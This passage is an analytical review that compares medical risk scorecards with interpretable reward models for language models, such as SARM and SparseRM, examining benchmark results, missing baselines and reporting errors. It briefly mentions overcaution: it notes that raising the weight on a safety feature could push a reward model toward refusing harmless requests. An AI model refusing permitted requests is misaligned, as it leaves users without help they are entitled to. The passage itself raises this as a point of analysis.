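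Liu, Zhong and colleagues' method gives the user a collection of scorecards. They show two for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One considers whether the lesion is oval, and the other adds a point for patients aged 45 or over. Both belong to what Semenova and colleagues call the Rashomon set, the set of models with almost equal accuracy, and a doctor can choose the one that better fits medical knowledge.

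### A card for seizure risk

Ustun, Rudin and neurologists at Massachusetts General Hospital used RiskSLIM to make 2HELPS2B, a scorecard that estimates a hospital patient's risk of having a seizure. Many of these seizures show up only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and continuous recording is expensive. The team had 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 possible inputs. The neurologists wanted the card to use at most six inputs and assign no points that contradicted medical knowledge.

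*Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020) lists the score's six items. The last two columns show how they apply to an invented patient who may have had a seizure before reaching the hospital.

| Item | Points | Present? | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating EEG pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 | no | 0 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 | yes | 1 |
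| Repeating pattern on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of that pattern | 1 | no | 0 |
| Earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts that may be seizure activity | 2 | no | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **3** |

The card's predicted risks follow the formula σ(total − 3), so this patient's total of 3 gives a risk of 50%. If the doctors learn that the suspected seizure was a faint, the total drops to 2 and the risk to 27%. If brief rhythmic bursts appear instead, the total rises to 5 and the risk to 88%.

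Struck and colleagues then tested the unchanged card on 2,111 new patients at six medical centers.

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Had a seizure, original patients | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Had a seizure, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.819 originally, a difference that could be due to chance. The card underestimates the risk at 2 points in both groups, but otherwise its predictions are close.

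The card loses some accuracy. A logistic regression with 26 to 29 inputs and fractional weights had an AUC of about 0.845 on the original data, roughly 0.025 higher than the card's. The neurologists later asked for a simpler card, with at most four inputs and several other restrictions, and the best possible one had an AUC of 0.801. A fifth input would have raised this to 0.816, but they decided it took too long to check.

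Under the same restrictions, the best card from the rounding methods had an AUC of only about 0.75. Anyone relying on those methods would have estimated that the simpler card lowered AUC by almost 0.10, when the actual loss was about 0.04. A weak result from an additive reward model could likewise come from poorly fitted weights. The AUC differences measure only the loss from using few inputs and whole-number points, not from adding up separate contributions, because the logistic regression does that too.

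### Comparisons that favor simple models

The broadest evidence concerns logistic regression, which is additive but isn't limited to whole-number points. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 medical studies with 282 usable comparisons between logistic regression and methods such as random forests and neural networks.

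The reviewers checked each comparison for five problems. The most common was biased or unclear testing, for example because researchers had tuned a model on the test data. The other four were differences in how researchers treated the two models, such as giving them different inputs. The reviewers rated a comparison as having a low risk of bias only if it clearly avoided all five.

| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Machine learning's advantage in log-odds of AUC | 95% confidence interval |
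|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| High | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.80, an advantage of 0.34 puts machine learning at about 0.85. In the fairer comparisons, machine learning has no advantage on average. The confidence interval for its AUC there runs from 0.77 to 0.83, so the review can't rule out a small gap like the one in TabArena.

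The studies were also mostly small, with medians of 1,250 patients, 19 candidate inputs, and 8 cases of the rarer outcome per input. Flexible models have little chance to learn complicated patterns from so few cases. Christodoulou and colleagues also excluded predictions from individual images or signals and models built on very high-dimensional data, so their result doesn't apply directly to text.

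Newer evidence is similar. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025) reviews models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The averages come from different studies, so they don't compare the methods directly, but the wide range for machine learning suggests that some of those models were overfitted. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025) argues that neither approach is best for all tabular medical data, and that better data would help more than a more complex model.

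The strongest scorecard results come from intensive care. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) extended FasterRisk so that users can limit the number of medical measurements and require the risk to consistently rise or consistently fall as a measurement increases. They trained the new program, GroupFasterRisk, on data from 30,238 patients to predict deaths in the hospital, then tested its scorecards on patients from other medical centers.

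| Score | Inputs | AUC at other centers |
|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | 0.871 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | 0.873 |

OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE are established risk scores. With ten inputs, the new scorecard does as well as SAPS II, which uses 17, and beats OASIS by about 0.04. With 40 inputs, it comes within 0.01 of APACHE, and it reaches most of that accuracy with 15.

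These cards are less simple than 2HELPS2B because one input can have several thresholds. In the 15-input card, age adds 0 points up to 45, then 4, 7, 11 and finally 13 points for patients over 80, which makes a GAM curve with whole-number steps. Using medical knowledge to require that some curves only rise or only fall made the cards easier to read and also improved predictions at the other centers.

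The table compares scorecards only with other risk scores. Zhu and colleagues also tested opaque models, and random forests had the highest AUCs. The forests used about a million parameters, while the scorecards used at most 82. The researchers call the performance of the forests and scorecards comparable. Rudin co-authored this study and the RiskSLIM and FasterRisk papers, so most of the evidence for optimized scorecards comes from one research group.

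### Early warning scores in hospitals

Hospitals use early warning scores to spot patients who are getting worse. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six of them on 362,926 hospital stays at seven sites in one US health system. The task was to predict whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die there or move to intensive care within 24 hours. For the last column, they set the alert thresholds so that each score caught roughly half of these deaths and transfers.

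| Score | Type | AUC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | proprietary, boosted trees | 0.895 | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | public card | 0.831 | 8.7% |
| NEWS | public card | 0.829 | 9.5% |
| Rothman Index | proprietary | 0.828 | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | proprietary | 0.808 | 6.3% |
| MEWS | public card | 0.757 | 8.2% |

Nurses can calculate the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) by hand from measurements such as pulse and blood pressure. It was more accurate than the Epic Deterioration Index, which Edelson and colleagues describe as the most widely available of these tools. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that the company behind the Epic index has not published its structure.

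But eCART was well ahead of every scorecard. At these thresholds, it would have raised an alert during 73,761 stays, compared with 115,301 for NEWS, and missed only 66 more of the 16,693 deteriorations than NEWS did. Its median warning came 22 hours ahead, compared with 31 for NEWS. Edelson and Churpek also helped develop eCART, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025), so some caution is appropriate. Still, eCART led at all seven sites, and the 0.066 gap in AUC is much larger than the differences in most of the comparisons above.

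It isn't clear how much of this gap comes from the additive format. A panel of experts chose the points for NEWS by hand, while eCART was trained on patient records and could use more kinds of measurements. In intensive care, an optimized card from GroupFasterRisk scored about 0.04 higher than an older card with the same number of inputs. A fairer test would fit an optimized card or a GAM to the same records and inputs as eCART. The study shows that a good opaque model can clearly beat a widely used card, but the gap might be smaller with the best possible card.

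### Why scorecards work, and how reward models differ

Much of the difficult work in 2HELPS2B comes before anyone adds up the points, when a neurologist has to turn hours of EEG into five yes-or-no answers using standard definitions on which trained readers usually agree. The card's success suggests that a simple sum can be enough when the features are good. However, a neurologist can explain why a pattern counts as a spike, whereas a dictionary feature has only its label. One version of SARM also has 144 active features, compared with six items in 2HELPS2B.

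The outcomes that scorecards predict are also noisy. About half of patients with three points on 2HELPS2B have a seizure, and changing the points can't separate patients with the same six answers. People's preferences between responses are noisy too, so in both cases the measured accuracy gap may understate a simple model's mistakes.

Doctors also have evidence that some scorecards keep working in new settings. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested 2HELPS2B, which was designed for continuous monitoring, on routine EEG recordings of 20 to 30 minutes at a hospital in Taiwan. Of the patients with one point, 12% later had a seizure, exactly the predicted share. All five recordings with at least four points preceded seizures, but five are too few to check the predicted risk. The equivalent for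 a reward model would be to freeze its weights and test them on preferences from new annotators and different kinds of prompts.

Finally, the person using a scorecard can check every line. If 2HELPS2B gives a surprising total, the doctor can recheck the EEG, correct an entry and recalculate the risk in seconds. During training, a reward model scores far more responses than people could check this way, and the policy receives each score without anyone reviewing the features behind it.

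## The case for reward models that add up sparse autoencoder features

The program RiskSLIM selected the six items on 2HELPS2B from 87 possible inputs, including EEG patterns that neurologists had already given standard definitions. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that makes one chatbot answer better than another. Some researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder to find the features, then name them afterwards. They argue that this gives a readable score, needs no new kind of annotation and loses no accuracy.

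Most of this case comes from two papers published in March 2026 in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI. Zhang and colleagues built SARM, an additive reward model with one weight for each dictionary feature. Liu and colleagues built SparseRM, which uses the same kind of dictionary but isn't additive. SparseRM is useful here mainly because its developers compared it with an opaque reward head on the same layer, which nobody has done for SARM.

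There is a mathematical reason to expect only a small loss. An ordinary reward head multiplies the activations h by a list of weights v. A good autoencoder rebuilds h from dictionary directions dᵢ, so that h ≈ b + Σ zᵢdᵢ. Substituting this into the ordinary score gives

v · h ≈ v · b + Σ (v · dᵢ) zᵢ.

The right-hand side is an additive reward model in which feature i has the weight v · dᵢ. The first term is a constant, so it doesn't affect preferences. Every linear head on the activations therefore has a counterpart on the features, and the two scores differ only by v · (h − ĥ), the part of the reconstruction error that the original head would have used. That part could still be important, because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations as a whole, and the information that separates a good answer from a bad one may be a small share of them.

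### How SARM works

Zhang and colleagues build the model in five steps.

1. They run a Llama-3 model on 50 million passages of web text and train an autoencoder on the activations halfway up the network. Most autoencoders learn from every token (a word or piece of a word). This one learns only from the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, because earlier research had found distinctive activation patterns there. The aim is a dictionary of themes that describe a whole sentence, such as harmful advice, and not of individual words.
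2. They remove all the layers above the middle one and attach the encoder in their place. The decoder has no further role.
3. They add the additive head, which reads the feature strengths at the answer's last token.
4. They train the model for three passes over about 80,000 preference pairs collected by the company Skywork, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Training changes the head and all the layers below the encoder, but not the encoder itself.
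5. They run the finished model on a different set of preference pairs, called RM-Bench, and collect the texts that activate each feature. GPT-4o then writes the feature labels.

The largest version, SARM-4B, is built from the first 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 32 layers and has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any one answer (*SARM* model card, Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

Removing half the network leaves SARM-4B with 4.3 billion parameters, compared with 7.5 billion for an ordinary reward model on the same base, so it takes less compute to run. Training a SARM doesn't take much compute either. Zhang and colleagues report 40 GPU-hours for the autoencoder and another 40, on more powerful chips, for the reward model.

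### Reading and editing the weights

Zhang and colleagues present ten labeled features, five with positive weights and five with negative ones. These are two of them.

| Feature | Label | Weight | Example of a text that activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | calculations and programming | +0.000801 | a remark that an approach makes code easier to reuse |
| 17289 | harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | advice to delete the records of a hack |

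In all ten cases, the sign is what a reader would hope for. But the ten are showcase examples, and the labels are only as accurate as GPT-4o's reading of the texts. For example, one text listed under "ethical considerations" only offers to answer more questions.

The size of a weight is harder to interpret because a feature's contribution also depends on the feature's strength. Feature 17289 would need a strength of about 570 to lower a score by half a point on its own. Unless strengths are often that large, a typical score must be the sum of many small contributions.

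Because the score is a sum, editing a weight has a predictable effect. Multiplying the weight of feature i by a constant c gives

new score = old score + (c − 1) · wᵢ · zᵢ.

Editing the weight of one sparse autoencoder feature changes the scores only of answers in which that feature is active. In an ordinary reward model's head, editing one weight shifts nearly every score, because almost all of the head's 4,096 inputs are nonzero for almost every answer.

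Zhang and colleagues tested this on safety. They searched the safety questions in RM-Bench for the feature most closely associated with preferred answers, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored all the answers in RewardBench 2, the benchmark they also use to measure accuracy. The scores of preferred answers to safety questions clearly rose, while the distribution of all other scores, including those of rejected answers to the same questions, hardly changed. This published experiment is a better test than the one in the preprint, where they selected the feature using RewardBench 2 itself.

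The formula already guarantees that answers without the feature keep the same scores. The experiment adds evidence that this feature is active mainly in preferred answers to safety questions, but the feature may simply detect refusals. Each safety question in the benchmark has one answer that rightly declines the request and three that comply (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench 2*, 2025). If the feature detects refusals, a larger weight would also favor refusing harmless requests. The experiment probably wouldn't reveal this, because few of the other answers in the benchmark are likely to be refusals. It also measures how scores shift, not whether the edited model ranks more answers correctly.

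### Results on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model scores four answers and passes if the correct one gets the highest score, so guessing earns 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of six domain scores. Four domains test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The fifth, Focus, tests whether the model gives on-topic answers higher scores. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one without scoring one correct answer much higher than another.

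The last two rows of this table are altered versions of SARM-4B.

| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of prompts* | *475* | *160* | *183* | *450* | *495* | *102* | *1,865* |
| SARM-4B | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
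| Autoencoder trained on all tokens | 68.0 | 40.6 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 71.5 |
| Random encoder | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 | 68.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretability "does not degrade alignment quality". SARM-4B has the highest overall score in their table, but the table leaves out stronger models. Malik and colleagues had already listed nine models with higher scores, including URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which is the same size as Skywork's model and scored 73.9. SARM-4B ranked 18th on the public leaderboard on December 11, 2025, with a score of 73.79, according to another of its model cards, *SARM*. This is close to the paper's 73.6, which suggests that the score itself is reliable.

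About 70% of the 1.8-point lead over Skywork's model comes from Ties, which has only 102 prompts but counts as much as any other domain. Averaged over the other five domains, the lead is 0.7 points. Three of the domains have so few prompts that each overall score has a sampling error of roughly 1.2 points, so the two models are best regarded as tied.

A lead of this size may also matter little in practice. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 candidate answers. The models' overall benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers, but scores on Focus and Ties, where SARM-4B does particularly well, predicted it less well. The researchers also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. When the reward model and the policy came from the same model family, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally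 good policies.

### What changing SARM's parts reveals

The two altered versions test whether the autoencoder contributes anything. Replacing its encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size lowers the score by 5.2 points. Training the autoencoder on all tokens instead of the ends of sentences lowers it by 2.1 points. A learned dictionary is therefore better than an arbitrary one, and Zhang and colleagues' choice of tokens probably helps. Ties again accounts for about half of each drop. Neither version has an ordinary head on the activations, so these results don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using the dictionary.

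Zhang and colleagues also varied the layer, the dictionary size and the number of active features in a smaller SARM built on the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The defaults are layer 14, a dictionary 16 times as long as the list of activations, and 144 active features.

| Setting | Overall scores |
|---|---|
| Layer the encoder reads | 7: 36.2, 10: 53.6, 14: 62.5, 21: 64.2, 28: 62.9 |
| Dictionary size, relative to the activations | 8×: 63.0, 12×: 62.6, 16×: 62.5, 24×: 63.9, 32×: 62.9 |
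| Active features | 48: 62.0, 96: 62.2, 144: 62.5, 196: 62.4, 240: 62.9 |

Depth affects the score a great deal in the lower half of the network but little above it, and dictionary size hardly affects it at all. The result for active features is the most encouraging for readability, because using 48 instead of 144 gives a person a third as many contributions to read for each answer and lowers the score by only half a point.

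The full results for layer 28 and for the 32× dictionary are probably not both right, because they match to two decimal places in five of the six domains and differ only in safety, at 85.50% and 85.55%. Two separately trained models with different depths and dictionaries would almost never agree so closely. The safety domain has 450 prompts, so 385 correct answers would give 85.55% when cut to two decimals, but no whole number of correct answers gives 85.50%. Most likely, somebody copied one row into the other's place and mistyped a digit. The Focus score for 240 active features also looks mistyped. It is listed as 70.77, but the overall score in that row is correct only if Focus is 77.77.

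The duplicate matters because the true score for the SARM at layer 28 may be missing. Ordinary reward heads use the last layer, so that SARM would be the natural one to compare with an ordinary reward model on the same base model.

### The missing baseline

To measure how much SARM's features reduce its accuracy, researchers would need to compare it with a Llama model cut at the same layer and trained on the same pairs in the same way, but with an ordinary head on the activations. Neither the preprint nor the published paper includes this model. Most of the competitors in Zhang and colleagues' comparison were trained on other data, and some are much larger. One of them, GPT-4.1, is a general chatbot that the benchmark's developers prompted to judge answers.

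Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 is the closest comparison. Skywork trained it from the same Llama model on the same 80,000 pairs, but kept all 32 layers and used its own training settings.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built RewardBench 2, lists ordinary reward models trained from the same base in its *Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2*. Two of them, trained only on the Skywork pairs, scored 66.6 and 70.5. They differed mainly in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. SARM-4B beats the better one by 3.1 points, but Zhang and colleagues trained it with a higher learning rate than either and made three passes over the data instead of one. Malik and colleagues found that extra passes can help ordinary reward models too.

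The same card shows roughly how much scores vary between runs. Three reward models trained on a mixture of Skywork's and Ai2's data, with identical listed settings, scored 71.7, 71.9 and 72.8. Three trained on Ai2's data alone scored 65.7, 67.5 and 69.4. Some of these runs may differ in ways the card doesn't list. Even so, SARM-4B's leads of 1.8 and 3.1 points are no larger than differences that can arise without a deliberate change to the reward head.

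These comparisons support the modest claim that a half-depth additive model, which sums 192 terms, can do about as well as full-depth opaque models given the same base model and preference pairs.

The comparisons can't show whether the features themselves reduce accuracy, because none includes an ordinary head on layer 16 trained with Zhang and colleagues' settings. If such a head scored 75, the features would be lowering accuracy by 1.4 points, even though SARM-4B beats the full-depth models, but if it scored 72, they would be raising it. Skywork has since released a second series of opaque reward models, including one on each of the two Llama models that SARM uses, but it trained them on different data, so they can't isolate the effect of the features either.

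### A fixed dictionary on top of changing layers

Adding up features restricts SARM less than it would if the features were fixed, because training also changes the layers that supply them. Suppose the head gives "cites a source" a positive weight. If people also like well-organized answers, the lower layers can learn to activate this feature for any well-organized answer, with or without a source. The predictions improve and the score is still an exact sum, but the feature now responds to both citations and good organization.

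In principle, the lower layers could compute nearly all of the answer's score and pass it to the head through a few features. An additive reward model could then match an opaque one while showing little about how it reached its scores. The model with the random encoder, whose features had no meaning at the start, still scored 68.4, about the same as several established reward models. So a high benchmark score isn't evidence that the features are meaningful.

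Zhang and colleagues have a partial answer, because they label the features after preference training, so the labels describe the features as the finished model uses them. But the autoencoder learned to separate patterns in the original model's activations, and nothing in the later training keeps those patterns separate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how consistent each feature's texts were, from 1 to 5. They report individual examples but no average rating, and no comparison from before preference training. They acknowledge in the preprint that autoencoder training offers "no guarantees that the features will align with human-desired concepts".

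A stricter test would keep the lower layers fixed and train only the head. The features then couldn't change to suit the preference data, so any accuracy lost by relying on them would be visible. Movva and colleagues used fixed text embeddings and found a small loss. Liu and colleagues also kept the language model fixed.

### How SparseRM works

SparseRM is for developers with little data and computing power. Liu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 preference pairs per task, using dictionaries that other researchers had already published. Most of their experiments use activations from layer 31 of 42 in the language model Gemma-2-9B-it.

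The first step is to choose features. For each feature, they compute

separation = share of preferred answers in which it is active − share of rejected answers in which it is active.

A feature that is active in 40% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones has a separation of 0.30. Liu and colleagues keep the 128 features with the highest separation and the 128 with the lowest. For questions that test truthfulness, these include features labeled "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks".

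Next, SparseRM discards the feature strengths and measures how far the activations point along each chosen feature's direction. This measurement, called a projection, is the inner product of h and dᵢ. If each direction has length 1 and the autoencoder reconstructs h well, then

h · dᵢ ≈ b · dᵢ + zᵢ + Σ zⱼ(dⱼ · dᵢ), where the sum covers all the other features j.

The projection therefore includes the feature's own strength plus a share of the strength of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Suppose "untrue remarks" is inactive, while a feature for sarcasm has a strength of 5 and the two directions overlap by 0.3. The sarcasm feature then adds 1.5 to the projection for "untrue remarks". Projections preserve more information than strengths because they are almost never exactly zero, but the feature labels describe them less accurately.

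SparseRM then feeds the 256 projections into a small neural network with 512 hidden units, which makes the model non-additive. The network has about 130,000 weights, whereas an additive head would need only 256. SparseRM is trained with a margin loss, which is zero once the preferred answer's score leads by a set amount and otherwise grows with the shortfall.

### Comparing sparse and dense inputs

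Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of input to the reward head on two safety datasets, SafeRLHF and Red-Teaming, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher.

| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the chosen features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
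| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Projections onto the chosen features' directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| All activations (dense) | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The last two rows show that SparseRM loses at most 0.3 points of accuracy by reducing 3,584 activation values to 256 projections. That is only a few pairs in test sets of about a thousand. Unlike the SARM comparisons, this one keeps the base model, layer and training data the same. However, Liu and colleagues chose layer 31 because SparseRM did best there, and the dense head might have done better on another layer.

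Selecting features adds 1.4 to 2.9 points over using random directions, which shows that the dictionary contains directions useful for predicting preferences. But random directions already give 88 to 93% accuracy, so most of the information is available from almost any set of 256 projections, including ones that nobody could interpret.

The first row is the most relevant to additive reward models because SARM also uses feature strengths. Strengths do worse than the full activations by 2.3, 1.9 and 2.2 points on the three datasets. These differences are modest but consistent, and they amount to 20 to 43% more errors. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the strengths convey too little about an answer because only a few of them are nonzero.

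This loss of about two points is only a rough estimate of how much accuracy an additive reward model would lose. It could be too low, because the head in this test was a neural network, and a plain weighted sum might have done worse. It could also be too high, because the head received only 256 features from a much larger dictionary. SARM has access to all of its features and learns from 80 times as many pairs. Its lower layers can also adapt to make the feature strengths more informative, which may be why its scores show no obvious loss.

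Training details can affect accuracy as much as the inputs do. When Liu and colleagues trained SparseRM with the Bradley–Terry loss instead of the margin loss, its accuracy fell by 0.4 points on SafeRLHF, 1.5 on Red-Teaming and 2.2 on TruthfulQA. Published comparisons between reward models trained differently can therefore easily hide or exaggerate a drop in accuracy of this size from using sparse features.

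### Performance on a policy's own answers

Liu and colleagues' strongest argument for sparse features comes from using the reward models in training. For each question, the policy writes one answer meant to be good and one meant to be bad. The reward model scores both, and Liu and colleagues discard the pair if the supposedly bad answer scores higher. The policy is then trained on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely without using a reward score. They repeat this cycle five times and report the best result.

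On the safety datasets, the score is how often the trained policy gives the preferred answer in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one. On TruthfulQA, it is how often the policy gives the correct answer the highest probability.

| Reward model used to filter pairs | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned reward model | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
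| Dense head on layer 31 | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| SparseRM | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

SparseRM did better than the dense head on all three datasets, although it was no more accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, meaning that a policy's answers differ from those in the reward model's training data. They think dense activations contain many details specific to the training data, so a head that relies on them makes more mistakes on new kinds of answers. The chosen directions leave out much of this detail.

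If this is right, tests on held-out pairs would understate the value of sparse features, because reward models are mostly used to score answers from a policy. A readable model could do slightly worse on those tests and still be the better one to train with.

The evidence for this is still thin. The differences are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 points, and each SafeRLHF result, based on 1,000 test pairs, has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. The reported scores are also the best of five rounds, so they partly reflect luck. Two opaque reward models that Liu and colleagues also tested scored 60.7 and 61.2 on Red-Teaming, higher than SparseRM.

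SparseRM also offers more direct evidence about distribution shift. It compares answers from the training data with answers the policy wrote, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The similarity was clearly higher for SparseRM's projections than for the full activations. But discarding information can raise similarity by itself. For example, the lists (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a similarity of −0.8, but keeping only the first number of each raises it to 1. The higher similarity could mean that SparseRM ignores only irrelevant differences, or that it ignores relevant ones too.

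Even if SparseRM generalizes better, the dictionary may not be the reason. The first layer of the dense head has about 1.8 million weights to learn from 1,000 pairs, while SparseRM's has about 131,000. A smaller head is less likely to overfit, whatever its inputs represent. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by filtering pairs with a same-sized head that uses random directions, but they tested that head only on ordinary held-out pairs. SparseRM also isn't an additive model, so the results provide no specific evidence about additive models.

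A later paper, *SteerRM* (2026), uses the same kind of dictionary to find features that respond to an answer's formatting, then suppresses them inside an existing reward model without further training. *SteerRM* criticizes SARM and SparseRM for requiring retraining or changes to the model's architecture, but it doesn't replicate either model or supply SARM's missing baseline.

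## The case for choosing the features by name instead of discovering them

In SARM, GPT-4o labels the features only after training has set their weights, and some of the labels may be wrong. Other researchers first name the qualities that should matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy or enough detail, then obtain a rating for each one and fit the weights. Readers therefore know what each feature should measure before they see its weight, and developers can leave out qualities they don't want to reward.

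### Rating answers on 13 named qualities

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) have a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, one at a time. They add the answer's length as a fourteenth feature, then rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data. Finally, they use logistic regression to fit one weight per feature under the Bradley–Terry formula, so a compositional preference model is an additive reward model with 14 weights.

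One published example is a question about the history of the Mona Lisa. Answer A attributes the painting to Leonardo da Vinci, and answer B to a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 rated both answers, and the paper lists five of the 14 ratings. A's lead over B is the sum of each feature's weight times A's rating minus B's rating on that feature.

| Feature | Weight | Rating of A | Rating of B | Adds to A's lead |
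|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 | 0.26 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 | 0.26 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.880 | 0.239 | 0.12 |
| Considers the context | 0.043 | 2.588 | −0.239 | 0.12 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.76** |

On these five features alone, the model gives A a 68% chance of being the preferred answer. B's rating for factual accuracy is visibly wrong, because it is above the training average of 0 even though B has the wrong painter and century.

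The weights are harder to interpret than the feature names. Go and colleagues fitted a second version using ratings from a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL. The weight on readability changed from 0.184 to −0.120, and the weight on helpfulness fell from 0.246 to 0.037. They describe the order of the weights as generally consistent except for a few features, but the rank correlation across all 14 features is only about 0.27. Most of the ratings rise and fall together, so the negative weight on readability doesn't show that people dislike readable answers.

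### Early comparisons with standard reward models

The first comparisons, from 2023, used language models that are now far out of date, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

Go and colleagues didn't report accuracy on held-out preference pairs, but *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) did for a similar model. Its logistic regression on 23 named features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. An opaque reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, had reached about 72%, but that figure comes from an earlier paper, so the two models may not have been tested on exactly the same pairs. Still, a gap of less than one point suggests that a short list of named qualities can capture most of what a large reward model learns from such data.

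Go and colleagues tested their models with best-of-16 sampling, in which a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Claude 2 then compared the chosen answer with a random one from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the chosen answer on two datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and SHP (questions posted online).

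| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Named features, rated by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Named features, rated by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard, built from Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Standard, trained on much more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison because they share a base model and training data. Named features lead by 15 points on HH-RLHF, while the 1.6-point lead on SHP is well within the margin of error.

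Splitting quality into 14 features explains little of the larger lead. When Go and colleagues kept only the question about helpfulness, the win rate on HH-RLHF was still 70.7%, so about three quarters of the lead came from asking a language model for even a single rating. They suspect that the standard model had too few preference pairs to learn from, and the last row of the table supports this.

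Having few weights made the models more stable. Go and colleagues trained two copies of each kind of model on separate halves of the data, then used one copy to choose among up to 256 answers and the other to score the chosen answers. The two copies agreed much more when they used named features, and about 500 preference pairs were enough for stable agreement.

They also trained models on labels from an existing reward model, which stood in for human judgment. They then checked whether the existing model's scores rose along with the new models' scores as the number of candidates grew. With Flan-T5-XL, the rank correlation was about 0.93 on both datasets for the model with named features, compared with 0.67 and 0.06 for the standard model.

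### Weights that change with the prompt

A compositional preference model uses the same weights for every prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and hardly at all when a user asks for help with mathematics.

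Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings for each answer, using rated examples from eight public datasets. The ratings include helpfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and the readability of code. A separate network called a gate reads the prompt and sets the weights:

r(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − λᵢ · verbosity)

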